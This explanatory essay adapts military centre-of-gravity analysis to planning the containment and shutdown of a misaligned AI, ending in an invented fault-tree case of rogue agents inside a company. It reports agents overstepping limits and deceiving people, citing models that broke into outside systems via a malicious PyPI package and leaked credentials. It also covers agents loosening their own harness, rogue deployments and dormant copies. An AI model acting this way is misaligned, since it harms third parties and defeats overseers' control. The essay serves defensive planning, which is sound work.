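# Finding the centres of gravity of a misaligned AI system when planning to contain or shut it down

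## What a deployed AI consists of and what it means to stop it

Containing or shutting down a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system means taking away something it needs to run or to act, such as the chips it runs on, the file that holds the trained model, its network connection and passwords, or the people who keep it going. The responders may be engineers at the company that developed the system, a customer's security staff, a cloud provider or a government. They may lack the time or authority to target all of these at once, so they have to choose among them. Military planners face a similar choice about an opponent, and many begin by looking for its centre of gravity, the source of its power to act.

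Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a news article from September 2026, explains that a powerful AI system runs across many computers. A company can turn off individual servers, but there is no single plug it can pull to stop them all.

### The parts of a deployed agent

The core of a deployed AI is a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that a developer builds around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. A model is defined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs come right. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised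 chips for weeks or months. The finished weights are a computer file, so copying them is cheap.

That file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips and gives it an input. Developers call this inference, and the chips, memory and power it takes are the system's inference compute. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that an AI that got hold of just ten chips for one hour could take thousands of actions in sequence.

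A running model still only turns inputs into outputs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that a language model becomes an agent only when the surrounding software, called the harness, supplies a loop and tools. In the loop, the harness passes a prompt to the model, carries out the action that the model's answer calls for, feeds the result back and repeats. The tools are the actions available to the model, such as searching the web or typing commands into a computer. An agent's performance can depend heavily on its harness. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one harness and 12% with another. Responders who disable the harness leave the weights untouched, but they may remove much of what the agent can do.

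The harness also holds the agent's limits, and Gertler and colleagues separate two kinds that people tend to merge. A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, networks and programs that the agent can reach. Permission rules determine what it may do inside that boundary without asking anyone. An agent can wreck a project folder without leaving its sandbox, and permission rules won't restrain a process that has already got out. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's agents found a path out of containment in July 2026. The limits can also change after people set them, because coding agents now write parts of their own harness. An agent could loosen a test, then give a tool wider access, then switch off the approval step that governed the tool. Responders who plan to stop an agent with a control inside the harness should first check that the control still works.

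An agent needs network access to affect anything beyond its own machine, and usually also credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder use a computer system. Often it needs both just to keep running. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers who keep their weights private generally offer the model through an interface they control. The loop may then run on a customer's laptop while the weights stay in a data centre, and every turn of the loop sends a request over the network under a key that the developer can cancel.

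Agents also leave files on disk. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), a study of attacks on agent software, describes memory files, which are text files, often human-readable, that the agent loads automatically at the start of each session. Some belong to a user and load every time, while others belong to a project and load only when the agent starts in that project's folder. The weights do not change as the agent works, so information usually passes from one session to the next through files like these.

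Finally, a deployed AI depends on people. Engineers keep the servers running and restart what crashes. Customers pay the bills. Users set the tasks and click "approve" when the agent asks to sign in somewhere or upload a file. Some users would object loudly if the service disappeared.

### Misalignment without a wish to survive

A misaligned AI pursues ends that its developer or operator did not intend. The cause is often training, which may reward an imperfect measure of what people want, or may teach a goal that fits the training examples but goes wrong in new circumstances. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment somewhat more broadly, to cover means as well as ends. They call an AI misaligned if it tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

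The broader definition is useful because an AI can do harm just by pursuing an assigned task too hard. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside parties' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. A machine that installed the package leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database. Anthropic called the behaviour reckless and found that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade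 oversight.

This fits the findings in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do, either to finish the tasks or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

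The absence of a survival goal is only partly reassuring for responders. An agent focused on its task has no special reason to hide spare copies of itself, but it may treat blocked access as one more obstacle. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address for its upload, could not pay for the phone number that registration required, and found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. An agent might well look for a similar way around a cancelled password.

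### Containment, shutdown and eradication

"Stopping" an AI can mean three things, and responders can achieve one without the others. Containment keeps the system from spreading or doing further harm, whether or not it still runs. Shutdown ends all running copies. Eradication removes every copy, account and planted file that the system could use to return.

Computer security distinguishes containment from eradication. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, describes containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication may follow, in which responders remove entry points and whatever lets the intruder persist, by deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and fixing the exploited flaws. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies this distinction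 to AI systems that have escaped human control. During containment, such a system may survive as long as it cannot operate freely.

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to maintain its online shop, and the agent starts deleting customers' orders because the deletions make a failing software test pass. The security team disconnects the machine and kills the process. The deletions stop, so containment has worked, and shutdown has too, because this was the only running copy. But the agent's memory file still contains a note it wrote earlier, saying that clearing out old orders fixes the test. When a colleague reconnects the machine and opens a new session to finish the repairs, the agent loads the note, runs into the same failing test and starts deleting orders again.

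Eradication failed in that case because of one line of text, and nobody, including the agent, had planned the recurrence. A virus scanner would probably have missed the note because it contains no malicious code. NIST recommends that responders identify every affected machine and service before they call an incident eradicated. With agents, that search has to include ordinary notes and instructions as well as programs.

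A system that works against its responders would be much harder to remove. Gruetzemacher warns that it might install dormant copies on scattered devices and activate them once people relax the containment measures. If responders lifted those measures before neutralising the threat, they would then have to contain the system all over again.

### Who holds the off switch

How far responders can get depends heavily on whose computers the system is running on. Three situations cover most cases.

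| Situation | Where the system runs | Who holds the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised service | On computers the developer owns or rents, with its permission | The developer |
| Internal rogue deployment | On the developer's or a customer's computers, without permission | The owner of those computers, once it finds out |
| Outside copy | On computers that neither the developer nor a customer controls | Whoever controls those computers |

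*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists the controls available to a developer that hosts its model as an authorised service: it can monitor how people use the model, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. Customers can also have more limited controls of their own. Axios describes a product from the software company Salesforce that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

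A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them, which is close to METR's definition. Redwood Research defines it as a deployment that lacks the developer's safety measures, which includes cases where an employee skips the safety steps out of laziness. Under either definition, a rogue deployment can be internal, meaning that it runs in the developer's own data centre. Starting one need not be difficult. Redwood Research estimates that a model with access to its own weights might do so with twenty lines of simple code.

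METR concluded from its study in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the finding offers limited reassurance about later models. The owner keeps a physical advantage because, as Redwood Research notes, a company knows where its data centre is and can shut down the whole site, though at great expense. When rogue agents run on a customer's machines but call the developer's model, the customer can shut down the machines or the developer can cut off access to the model.

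An outside copy can exist because someone stole the weights, because the AI copied them out itself, or because the developer published them for anyone to download. A published copy need not be rogue, since the person running it may know exactly what it is doing. In all three cases, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer has lost every lever listed above over that copy. Others can retrain it, strip out its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools and pass it on without the developer's help or knowledge. Somebody still controls the computers it runs on, but responders may not know who that is or may have no authority over them.

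California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill that never became law, had the same limit. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which covered the training of such a model and the models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A developer could have met the bill's terms in full while a copy outside its control kept running.

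A single incident can also pass from one situation to the next. An agent working as an authorised service might start a small unauthorised process on the same machines, and that process might use its hour of computing time to look for somewhere it can run for longer. Different people control the off switch at each step, and a measure that would have ended the incident on the first day may do nothing by the third. Responders therefore need some idea, before an incident begins, of which part to target first and why.

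## How military planners find a centre of gravity, and why some would stop

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz set out the idea that an opponent has a centre of gravity in *On War*, published posthumously in 1832. Echevarria's *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* (2003) traces the term to physics, and probably to lectures by the physicist Paul Erman, who taught at the Berlin war college that Clausewitz ran. A body's centre of gravity is the point at which its weight balances, and a blow there can topple it. Clausewitz thought that armies and states had an equivalent, and that a commander should find it and direct every available blow at it.

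### The hub and the army

Readers still disagree about what Clausewitz meant, partly because of a translation. The standard English version, by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, calls the centre of gravity "the hub of all power and movement, on which everything depends". Strange and Iron (2004) point out in *Center of Gravity* that the German phrase, *ein Zentrum der Kraft und Bewegung*, simply means "a center of power and movement". A wheel turns around its hub, so the word "hub" suggests something separate from the army, from which the army draws its power.

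Strange and Iron think that by "centre of gravity" Clausewitz meant the army itself, or at least its main body. Elsewhere he places the centre of gravity where the mass is densest, and he describes a major battle as a collision between two centres of gravity. A seaport or a supply road can't collide with anything, so on this reading a centre of gravity is an active agent, either a force that strikes blows or the people who supply the will to fight.

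Echevarria reads the same German differently. He translates the phrase as "a focal point of force and movement", and he notes that Clausewitz never used *Quelle*, the German word for "source", to describe the centre of gravity. For Echevarria, the centre is whatever holds the enemy's forces together and pulls them in one direction. His best evidence is Clausewitz's verdict on the campaign of February 1814, when Napoleon faced a Prussian army under Blücher and a larger Austrian one under Schwarzenberg. Napoleon beat each in turn but destroyed neither. Clausewitz thought he should have kept attacking Blücher, who had fewer men but was more enterprising and drew the others along with him. If Napoleon had defeated Blücher decisively, the Austrians would have withdrawn too.

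The book gives some support to both readings. Clausewitz names the armies of Alexander and Frederick the Great as centres of gravity, but he also names the capital of a state torn by factions, the common interest that unites an alliance, and the leaders and public opinion behind a popular uprising. Strange and Iron have to argue that he meant the people in the capital, not the city itself. Echevarria's reading fits the whole list more easily, but it gives a planner less guidance. Many things can hold an enemy together, and Clausewitz left no procedure for picking one because he expected commanders to use their judgement.

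Strange and Iron add that a centre of gravity exists only in relation to a particular opponent, a point that translators had obscured. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Republican Guard, with its tanks and artillery, may have been Iraq's centre of gravity against the Kurds, but against the American-led coalition it was more likely the Fedayeen, irregular fighters who held cities along the supply lines from Kuwait.

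### Working down to the weak points

In 1996 Joe Strange, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, published a scheme that separated the centre of gravity from the weak points through which an attacker might reach it. He and Richard Iron, a British colonel, developed it in *Understanding Centers of Gravity and Critical Vulnerabilities (Part 2 of 2)*. Western staffs now widely use some version of it, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) adds helpful rules of grammar.

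The analysis has four levels. Planners first name the centre of gravity, such as an armoured corps. They then list its critical capabilities, the things the corps must be able to do to reach its goal, written as verbs such as "defend this area" or "counter-attack". Next they list the critical requirements, the resources and conditions that each capability needs, written as nouns such as fuel, a command system or good weather. Finally, they identify the critical vulnerabilities, which are requirements that are already deficient, or that planners can attack or influence, and whose loss would disable a capability.

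A sample table in Marine Corps University's *4-21 COG Analysis Val* illustrates the last step. It lists "logistic support" as an imaginary enemy's requirement and "logistic lines" as the matching vulnerability. Logistic support is too general to bomb, so planners need a target with a location, such as a road or a convoy. NATO adds that a weak point counts only if the attacker has the means and the political will to exploit it, and that some requirements are vulnerable only at certain times or places. *What Are Iran's Centers of Gravity and How Are They Being Attacked?*, from the newsletter spencerguard, focuses on requirements that are exposed, fragile or difficult to replace; an enemy that has a spare loses very little when the original is destroyed.

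Strange's order has an obvious weakness. If the planners name the wrong centre at the start, everything they write underneath it may be wrong as well. Dale Eikmeier, who taught at the US Army's staff college, therefore begins with the enemy's ends, ways and means, and the centre comes out near the end. The training course *How to Complete Center of Gravity (CG) Analysis* sets out his steps in this order:

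1. Determine the enemy's objective.
2. Determine the ways the enemy can reach it. The essential actions are the critical capabilities.
3. Determine the means those actions need. These are the critical requirements.
4. Ask which of the means can itself perform the critical capability. That one is the centre of gravity, and the rest stay on the list as requirements.
5. Look among the requirements for critical vulnerabilities.

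The course applies this to a unit in the Battle of France whose objective is to delay an advance, which it does by disrupting the advancing troops. The unit is the centre of gravity because it does the disrupting. It needs fuel, space, time and a command structure, but none of these can disrupt anything by itself. CLAWS's *Centre of Gravity Analysis* (2026) calls this the "does/uses" test, because the centre does the action and uses everything else. Eikmeier's 2016 definition follows from this test: "the primary entity that inherently possesses the critical capabilities to achieve the objective".

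Milan Vego, whose method the US Naval War College teaches, also ties the centre to an objective. He defines it as the source of massed strength or leverage whose loss would most decisively affect someone's ability to accomplish a given military aim. A fleet trying to win one battle and a government trying to win the war have different aims, and so different centres. According to *The Primacy of COG Planning*, the US Navy's planning manual uses Vego's work to identify a centre and Strange's to analyse it.

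NATO permits planners to start from either end of the analysis, but it recommends starting with capabilities, especially for less experienced staff. This makes them less likely to choose the wrong centre of gravity, and they may also notice weak points unrelated to the right one. NATO also gives three checks for a physical centre of gravity. The candidate must be the main entity the enemy is using to reach its objective, it must possess or enable the most critical capabilities, and defeating it must defeat the enemy's plan. If a candidate fails the first check but is still essential, it goes on the list of requirements.

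### The U-boats in the Atlantic

The German submarine campaign of the Second World War shows how the levels relate to each other. Germany's objective was to starve Britain of food, fuel and weapons by sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. Its centre of gravity was the U-boat force in the Atlantic. The force easily passes Eikmeier's test because the U-boats hunted and sank the ships, using torpedoes, ciphers and fuel to do so. It also meets NATO's three conditions, since Germany had no other means of cutting the Atlantic route on that scale.

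| What the U-boats had to do (critical capability) | What they needed for it (critical requirement) | What the Allies could reach (critical vulnerability) |
|---|---|---|
| Find convoys | Lines of boats across the likely routes, which headquarters positioned by radio | The radio cipher, which Allied codebreakers read for long periods |
| Gather a pack around a convoy | Radio reports from the boat in contact, and fast running on the surface | The transmissions, which gave away a boat's position, and surfaced boats, which radar could detect |
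| Attack and get away | Waters beyond the range of Allied aircraft | The gap in mid-Atlantic, once long-range aircraft and escort carriers could cover it |
| Stay on patrol | Fuel and supplies, from French ports or from supply submarines | The supply submarines, because Germany had so few |

The French ports are missing from the right-hand column because, with the bombs of the time, they were a critical requirement but not a critical vulnerability. The U-boats could hardly have operated without them. Early in 1943 Allied bombers wrecked the towns of Lorient and Saint-Nazaire, but the boats were under several metres of reinforced concrete and were almost undamaged.

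NATO distinguishes between attacking a centre of gravity directly and making it ineffective indirectly, and the Allies did both. When they read the German cipher, they could steer convoys around the waiting U-boat packs, which left the U-boats afloat but unable to find targets. They also attacked the U-boats directly. In May 1943 they sank about forty, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German navy, withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes.

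This account relies on hindsight, since Strange published his scheme half a century after 1943. German rigidity also contributed to the outcome. In *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, Lloyd and MacKay (2025) argue that U-boats should have switched to "browning", firing torpedoes into the mass of a convoy instead of at chosen ships. They argue that this would have increased sinkings and might have averted the rout of May 1943. The Allies feared such a change, but the Germans never made it. Lloyd and MacKay blame Dönitz's methods, a Nazi culture of heroism and the lack of operational research (the scientific study of which tactics work). Even with the same vulnerabilities, an opponent that studied its own losses could have given the Allies a much harder year.

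### An actor, a source of power or a weakness

The US armed services adopted the centre of gravity in the 1980s and 1990s, and each gave it a meaning that suited its own way of fighting. The Marine Corps, a small force that prefers to strike at weakness, at first equated the centre with the enemy's key vulnerabilities. It later separated the two and, as Echevarria reported in 2003, came to define centres of gravity as "any important sources of strength". The Army looked for a single source of strength. The Air Force treated centres of gravity as a collection of points to bomb. The Navy also looked for a single centre, but accepted that it might not be strong, as long as the enemy needed it to keep fighting.

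The joint definition meant to settle the matter defined centres of gravity as the "characteristics, capabilities, or locations" from which a force derives its freedom of action, strength or will. Strange and Iron object that an army is none of these, although the same official text gives a military force as an example. Echevarria (2012), in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy*, quotes the newer US wording, which defines the centre as a "source of power" that provides strength, freedom of action or the will to act. Strange had once written of "primary sources" of strength too, so the word "source" alone doesn't show which view a writer holds.

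The US planning manual, Joint Publication 5-0, hasn't narrowed the term much. *Can Clausewitz's “Center of Gravity” Survive the Digital Age?* (Mitchell, 2026) counts twelve characteristics in the 2020 edition, including that a centre exists at each level of warfare, may be transitory and can shift between phases of a campaign. NATO's June 2026 edition keeps the phrase "primary source of power" but requires the centre to be an entity, such as a leader, a task force or a determined population. An ideology doesn't qualify, though it may be a critical requirement if a leader needs it to inspire followers. In practice, NATO has moved close to Strange and Iron's view, but it keeps the word "source", which Echevarria objects to.

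Leaving this vague caused problems in the Gulf War of 1991. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, named three Iraqi centres of gravity: Saddam Hussein, the Republican Guard, and the country's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. His air commander, General Charles Horner, named twelve, ranging from the national leadership to railways, airfields and ports. By Eikmeier's test, most of the items on Horner's list are things a centre of gravity uses, as an army uses a railway, rather than centres of gravity themselves. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Purvis, who led a team of planners for the ground war, later admitted that the headquarters staff had come to focus more on identifying the centre than on deciding what to do with it.

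The disagreement over definitions matters less when planners choose targets, since both commanders would have attacked some of the same places, than when they judge whether an attack has worked. A destroyed actor can do nothing more, but one that has only lost a source of power may find another. The same ambiguity applies to an AI system's computing power, which could be a centre of gravity under the US definition but only a requirement under Strange and Iron's.

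Destroying one centre of gravity may also leave another intact. Strange and Iron divide them into physical centres, which do the fighting, and moral centres, which are the leaders, ruling elites or strong-willed populations that decide to keep resisting. In 1991 the coalition defeated the Republican Guard and achieved its limited objective of freeing Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein, whom Strange and Iron class as a moral centre, remained in power.

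### The case for dropping the term

In *Stop Looking for the Center of Gravity* (2014), Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London, wanted to ban the expression. He had written one long definition to cover every version he had come across, and he had seen no evidence that decades of effort had improved the conduct of military operations. He suspected that planners often began with whatever they could hit most effectively and then declared it the centre of gravity. A ruling party may depend on a brutal interior ministry, for example, but bombing the ministry's offices after everyone has moved out won't weaken it much.

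Freedman's deeper objection is that the metaphor assumes a system that can't adapt. A social organisation that loses a key part may reorganise into something sturdier instead of collapsing, and a government that replaces a fallen one may be just as hostile and harder to manage. The most damaging target also isn't always a sensible one. Cutting off a country's power and water might make it ungovernable, but it would stay ungovernable for whoever took over next. Freedman would have planners ask, "What is the position you wish to reach?" and then think in stages, assuming that the first move rarely ends the matter and that the opponent will respond.

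Those who replied conceded a good deal. In *Strategy: Renewing the Center of Gravity*, Daniel Steed agrees that the concept has failed in its current form, but he would repair it because strategists have nothing to replace it with. He thinks it lacks an account of how destroying a target produces a political result. At Suez in 1956, Britain mainly wanted to bring down President Nasser, but it carried out a plan to seize the canal zone. Steed concludes that the British chose a geographical centre when they needed a political one. Asking Freedman's question would arguably have exposed the same mistake with less theory.

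NATO's newest doctrine addresses part of the criticism. Its analysis table requires planners to state the condition in which they want to leave the enemy's centre of gravity and the conditions they must avoid. In one example, they must not reduce the enemy's armour and artillery by more than half, because the region will need them for stability after the war. NATO also accepts that an enemy who loses one centre may switch to a plan that relies on a different one, so planners have to keep repeating the analysis. Echevarria had already pointed out in 2003 that repetition helps only if planning keeps pace with the change and leaders can redirect their efforts midstream. If an opponent adapted faster than its attackers could plan, they would be targeting a centre it no longer relied on.

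Echevarria's own doubts concern opponents too loosely connected to have a centre of gravity. His test is whether action against the enemy in one place will have a decisive effect in the others. Germany in the First World War faced two centres of gravity, one Anglo-French and one Russian. He warned that success against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan might not bring down its cells in Europe or Singapore. If the parts can fight on separately, searching for a centre wastes time and may encourage false confidence in a knockout blow. His 2012 article adds that even a fatal blow can leave an enemy able to retaliate, like a spider whose legs keep striking after it is dead. He wants officers to learn when not to look for a centre of gravity as well as they learn how to find one.

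He applies the test unevenly, though. He names al-Qaeda's shared hatred of apostasy as its centre of gravity. That hatred may have united the cells, but it gives a planner very little to attack. NATO would call it a requirement and look for the people who use it.

John Haines's *Strategy: Does the Center of Gravity Have Value?*, another reply to Freedman, takes the argument about networks further. Insurgent cells in Iraq came together to carry out an attack, swap intelligence or trade weapons, then dispersed, sometimes never to work together again. Their opponents could cause such a movement minor disruption without coming close to destroying it. Haines still opposes banning the concept, because it helps explain why powerful armies struggle in these wars. The army has a centre of gravity that its enemy can target for a decisive blow, while the insurgents may not have one. Haines also draws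 an analogy with quantum mechanics, but his point about insurgents doesn't depend on it.

NATO allows a whole network to count as the actor, and lists "a regional network of insurgent cells" among its examples of a centre of gravity. This keeps the method usable, but the label doesn't show whether a single blow would bring the network down. The lower levels of the analysis are more useful here. Cells with no common commander may still buy from the same supplier or talk over the same channel, and planners can look for such shared requirements whether or not a centre exists. They might do the same with a network of hijacked computers.

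Mitchell would make that the standard method. He argues that the single centre of gravity suited Napoleonic armies, which fought within sight of each other on land and sea, but not forces that also fight in the air, in space and over computer networks. Planners would still work out critical capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities, for each domain and level of command, but would no longer have to name a centre. If the enemy has one, he expects the resulting plan to bring it down anyway. Fox and Kopsch's *Moving Beyond Mechanical Metaphors* had likewise suggested in 2017 that some of Clausewitz's metaphors might have outlived their use.

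The best argument for identifying a centre of gravity is that it narrows the list of weak points, which can run to hundreds in a large organisation. Huba Wass de Czege, a retired US Army general whom Echevarria quotes, said that thinking about the centre of gravity quickly shows which vulnerabilities are "interesting but a waste of resources" because they lead nowhere useful. This helps, but planners can do much of the same sorting by looking at the enemy's objective. If losing a requirement wouldn't disable any capability the objective depends on, they can cross it off without agreeing on a centre. Echevarria observed in 2012 that staffs were already working this way, starting with the capabilities that affected their mission.

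Military institutions still use the term. It remains in NATO's new edition, and the Jamestown Foundation's *New Emphases in the PLA's Operational Centers of Gravity* describes a Chinese military writer, Xu Shiyong, who was still developing the idea in October 2025 under the headings of anticipation, strike and control.

### The same analysis on one's own side

Planners also look for their own centre of gravity. Vego's definition covers "the enemy's or one's own" ability to reach an objective, and NATO tells staffs to analyse the Alliance and its members as well as the adversary. Staffs consider how their own side sees its centre and how the adversary probably sees it. The second view helps them predict where the adversary will strike. For each vulnerability, they ask how an opponent could cause or exploit it and how to prevent that. In the Marine Corps course, planners use the results to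 work out how to protect their own force.

The analysis can also change the plan of attack, because an operation has its own requirements, which the opponent may be able to disrupt. In the Atlantic, the Allies needed to read the German cipher to steer convoys away from danger. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic U-boats, and the Allies lost access to that traffic for most of the year. German codebreakers were also reading the cipher that the Allies used to direct their convoys. The Allies were slow to take account of this vulnerability and did not replace the cipher until June 1943.

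## Mapping what a misaligned AI needs

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full centre-of-gravity analysis of an AI system. The analysis below is a reconstruction that applies the military method to the parts of a deployed agent.

The closest published work is Gruetzemacher's list of five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. He argues that an advanced AI would need all five to function worldwide, though some of them might be enough to sustain it in one region. These are effectively critical requirements, but they suit an AI that has already spread across the world, whereas an agent that escaped recently needs passwords far more than factories.

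Other methods help people prepare for an incident or notice one, but responders still have to choose which of the AI's needs to cut off. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts loss-of-control scenarios by how concentrated the AI is, whether the harm is tangible and whether the AI has been improving itself. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* set out five warning levels, starting at level 0, where nobody has seen any sign of trouble.

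### Six things the agents must be able to do

The analysis starts with the opponent's objective, which is harder to establish for an AI than for an army. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were pursuing only their assigned tasks. An agent like that has to run, act through tools and sometimes gain access to other people's accounts. An AI trying to outlast its responders would also have to persist through restarts and clean-ups, and would probably have to coordinate its copies and get help from people. Responders seldom know at first which kind of AI they are dealing with, so it is safer to list all six capabilities and cross some off later.

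| Critical capability | Critical requirements | When responders could exploit them |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Weights, inference compute, electricity, a harness | They know who owns the chips, the owner will act, and no copy of the weights is out of reach |
| Act through tools | Network access, tools, permissions | Traffic passes through equipment they control, and the agent cannot rewrite its own limits |
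| Gain access | Credentials, unrepaired software flaws | The issuer knows which credentials have leaked and can cancel them all |
| Coordinate copies | A shared channel or shared files, a common plan | The copies depend on one channel, and responders know which |
| Persist | Storage, memory files, spare accounts, planted programs | They can search everywhere the agent was able to write |
| Win human help | People with money or access, and a way to contact them | The helpers do not realise what they are helping, or would stop if someone told them |

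The last column contains conditions because a requirement is vulnerable only if the adversary can affect it, as Eikmeier (2014) points out in *After the Divorce*. The same chip may be easy to target in the developer's data centre but impossible to target in a stranger's basement.

Some requirements appear in one row but matter in several. A stolen key might give an agent its computing power, network access and storage, so cancelling that key could disable all three. Other requirements can replace each other. Either people or robots could replace failed chips, so an AI doesn't need the robots Gruetzemacher discusses while people do that work. Gruetzemacher says little about credentials, coordination between copies or human help, so those rows are the most likely to need revision.

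Nearly everything in the table lies outside the model, which helps responders because they can rarely change a model's capabilities during an incident. Apollo Research similarly considers capability-based methods too immature to support systematic governance, and proposes working on the AI's deployment setting, the actions open to it there and its permissions.

### Agents, weights or chips

Eikmeier's test separates whatever performs the essential action from the things it uses. CLAWS repeats his example of a railway that exists to move freight. The locomotive is the centre of gravity because it moves the freight, while the track, fuel, signals and drivers are requirements.

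By this test, the running agents are the centre of gravity because they choose the next step, type the commands and write the messages. The weights are a file, and neither they nor the chips can break into a database unless an agent is running. Strange and Iron would agree, since they think a centre of gravity has to be an active agent. Human collaborators are harder to classify because people can act too. Someone who pays a bill or approves a login for the agents is a requirement. But an employee who took the weights out of the building and ran them at home would be doing the essential work, and could reasonably be considered the centre of gravity.

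The US definition, under which a centre of gravity is the "source of power" behind an opponent's strength or will, gives a different result. The weights contain the model's skills and whatever goals it picked up in training, so they could count as the source of both its strength and its will. But the chips determine how many copies can run and how fast, which is also a kind of strength. The definition offers no way to choose between the weights and the chips.

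According to CLAWS, Milan Vego's version of the concept allows hostages to be the centre of gravity in a hostage-taking, because the captor uses them as leverage. Patients might similarly be the centre of gravity of an AI that ran a hospital's systems, if fear for their safety was the main reason people kept it switched on.

The choice of centre affects when a planner declares success. A team that treats the weights as the centre may lock away every copy and report that the job is done while agents that have already loaded the weights into memory keep running. If the team treats the chips as the centre, it may switch off a whole cluster and miss the agents that moved the night before. A team that treats the running agents as the centre has to check whether any of them are still running, which is what everyone is worried about.

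That check isn't enough, though, because agents are easier to replace than armies. An armoured corps is hard to destroy and may take years to rebuild, but one command can kill a running agent and another can start its replacement. Eikmeier says that a system without an entity capable of reaching the objective must "find or create" one. Anybody with the weights and some chips can do that in minutes. So responders need to establish both that no agent is running and that nothing they have left in place will start another. The second takes most of the work and depends on the system's requirements.

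RAND's *Vulnerability Assessment Method Pocket Guide*, which uses Eikmeier's definition, compares finding the centre of gravity to removing the queen from a beehive instead of swatting thousands of workers. Agents that share the same weights have no equivalent of the queen, because if responders shut down the one giving orders, any of the others could take over. CLAWS warns that searching for a single doer can oversimplify when a group shares the capabilities, as in a terrorist organisation, and a few hundred cooperating agents would fit that description well.

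RAND also concedes that planners may get the centre wrong, and sees the exercise as valuable mainly for what they learn while doing it. Phil Ridderhof, a US Marine colonel who commented on Eikmeier's article, called any centre that planners name a hypothesis, and complained that plans normally include no effort to test it once operations begin. Responders to an AI incident are better placed to test theirs, since they can often cut off one machine, watch what the agents do and correct the map before acting on the rest.

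### Requirements with spares

A table of requirements doesn't show which ones have backups. If the agents can use any of three chip clusters, switching off one may achieve little, even though compute is essential.

Safety engineers handle this problem with fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts how the agency once calculated a mission's chance of success and got an unacceptably low answer, which discouraged it from making such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry had started calculating its risks after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

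IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes the two main gates, or connections between events, in a fault tree. Under an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough to cause the failure. Under an AND gate, all of them must happen together, as when every backup has to fail before the system does. A tree of needs has the gates the other way round. If an agent can run on either of two clusters, its tree of needs has an OR gate, but the matching fault tree has an AND gate because the agent will stop only if it loses both.

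Consider an invented case, in which every name and number is fictional. A few hundred agents are running without permission inside an AI company and attacking outside systems. To continue, they need all of the following:

- the weights; AND
- compute, from the research cluster OR the test cluster OR a rented cloud account; AND
- a channel to the outside, through the company's internet gateway OR a private link to a business partner.

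A cut set is any set of removals that stops the attack. It is minimal if restoring any one part would let the agents resume. Responders could remove the six parts in 63 combinations, but only three are minimal cut sets: the weights alone, all three sources of compute, and both channels. The weights are a single point of failure, because removing them is enough to stop the attack.

The company's staff estimate how long each part would take to remove, how long the agents would need to replace it, and how many people would lose a service in the meantime.

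| Part | Time to remove | Time to replace | People who lose a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 hours | 60 days | 900,000 |
| Research cluster | 1 hour | 7 days | 1,000 |
| Test cluster | 2 hours | 5 days | 2,000 |
| Rented cloud account | 6 hours | 3 days | 12,000 |
| Internet gateway | 1 hour | 2 days | 300,000 |
| Partner link | 3 hours | 1 day | 20,000 |

Removing the weights means taking the file off every server and unloading it from every chip, since the agents could copy it back from any machine that still had it. The company's customers use the same weights, so they would all lose their service.

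If the staff prepare the removals in parallel and carry them out at the same moment, a cut takes effect after the longest removal time among its parts and holds for the shortest replacement time. The number of people affected is the sum of those affected by each removal, assuming that nobody uses two of the services.

| Minimal cut set | Takes effect after | Holds for | People who lose a service |
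|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 hours | 60 days | 900,000 |
| All three sources of compute | 6 hours | 3 days | 15,000 |
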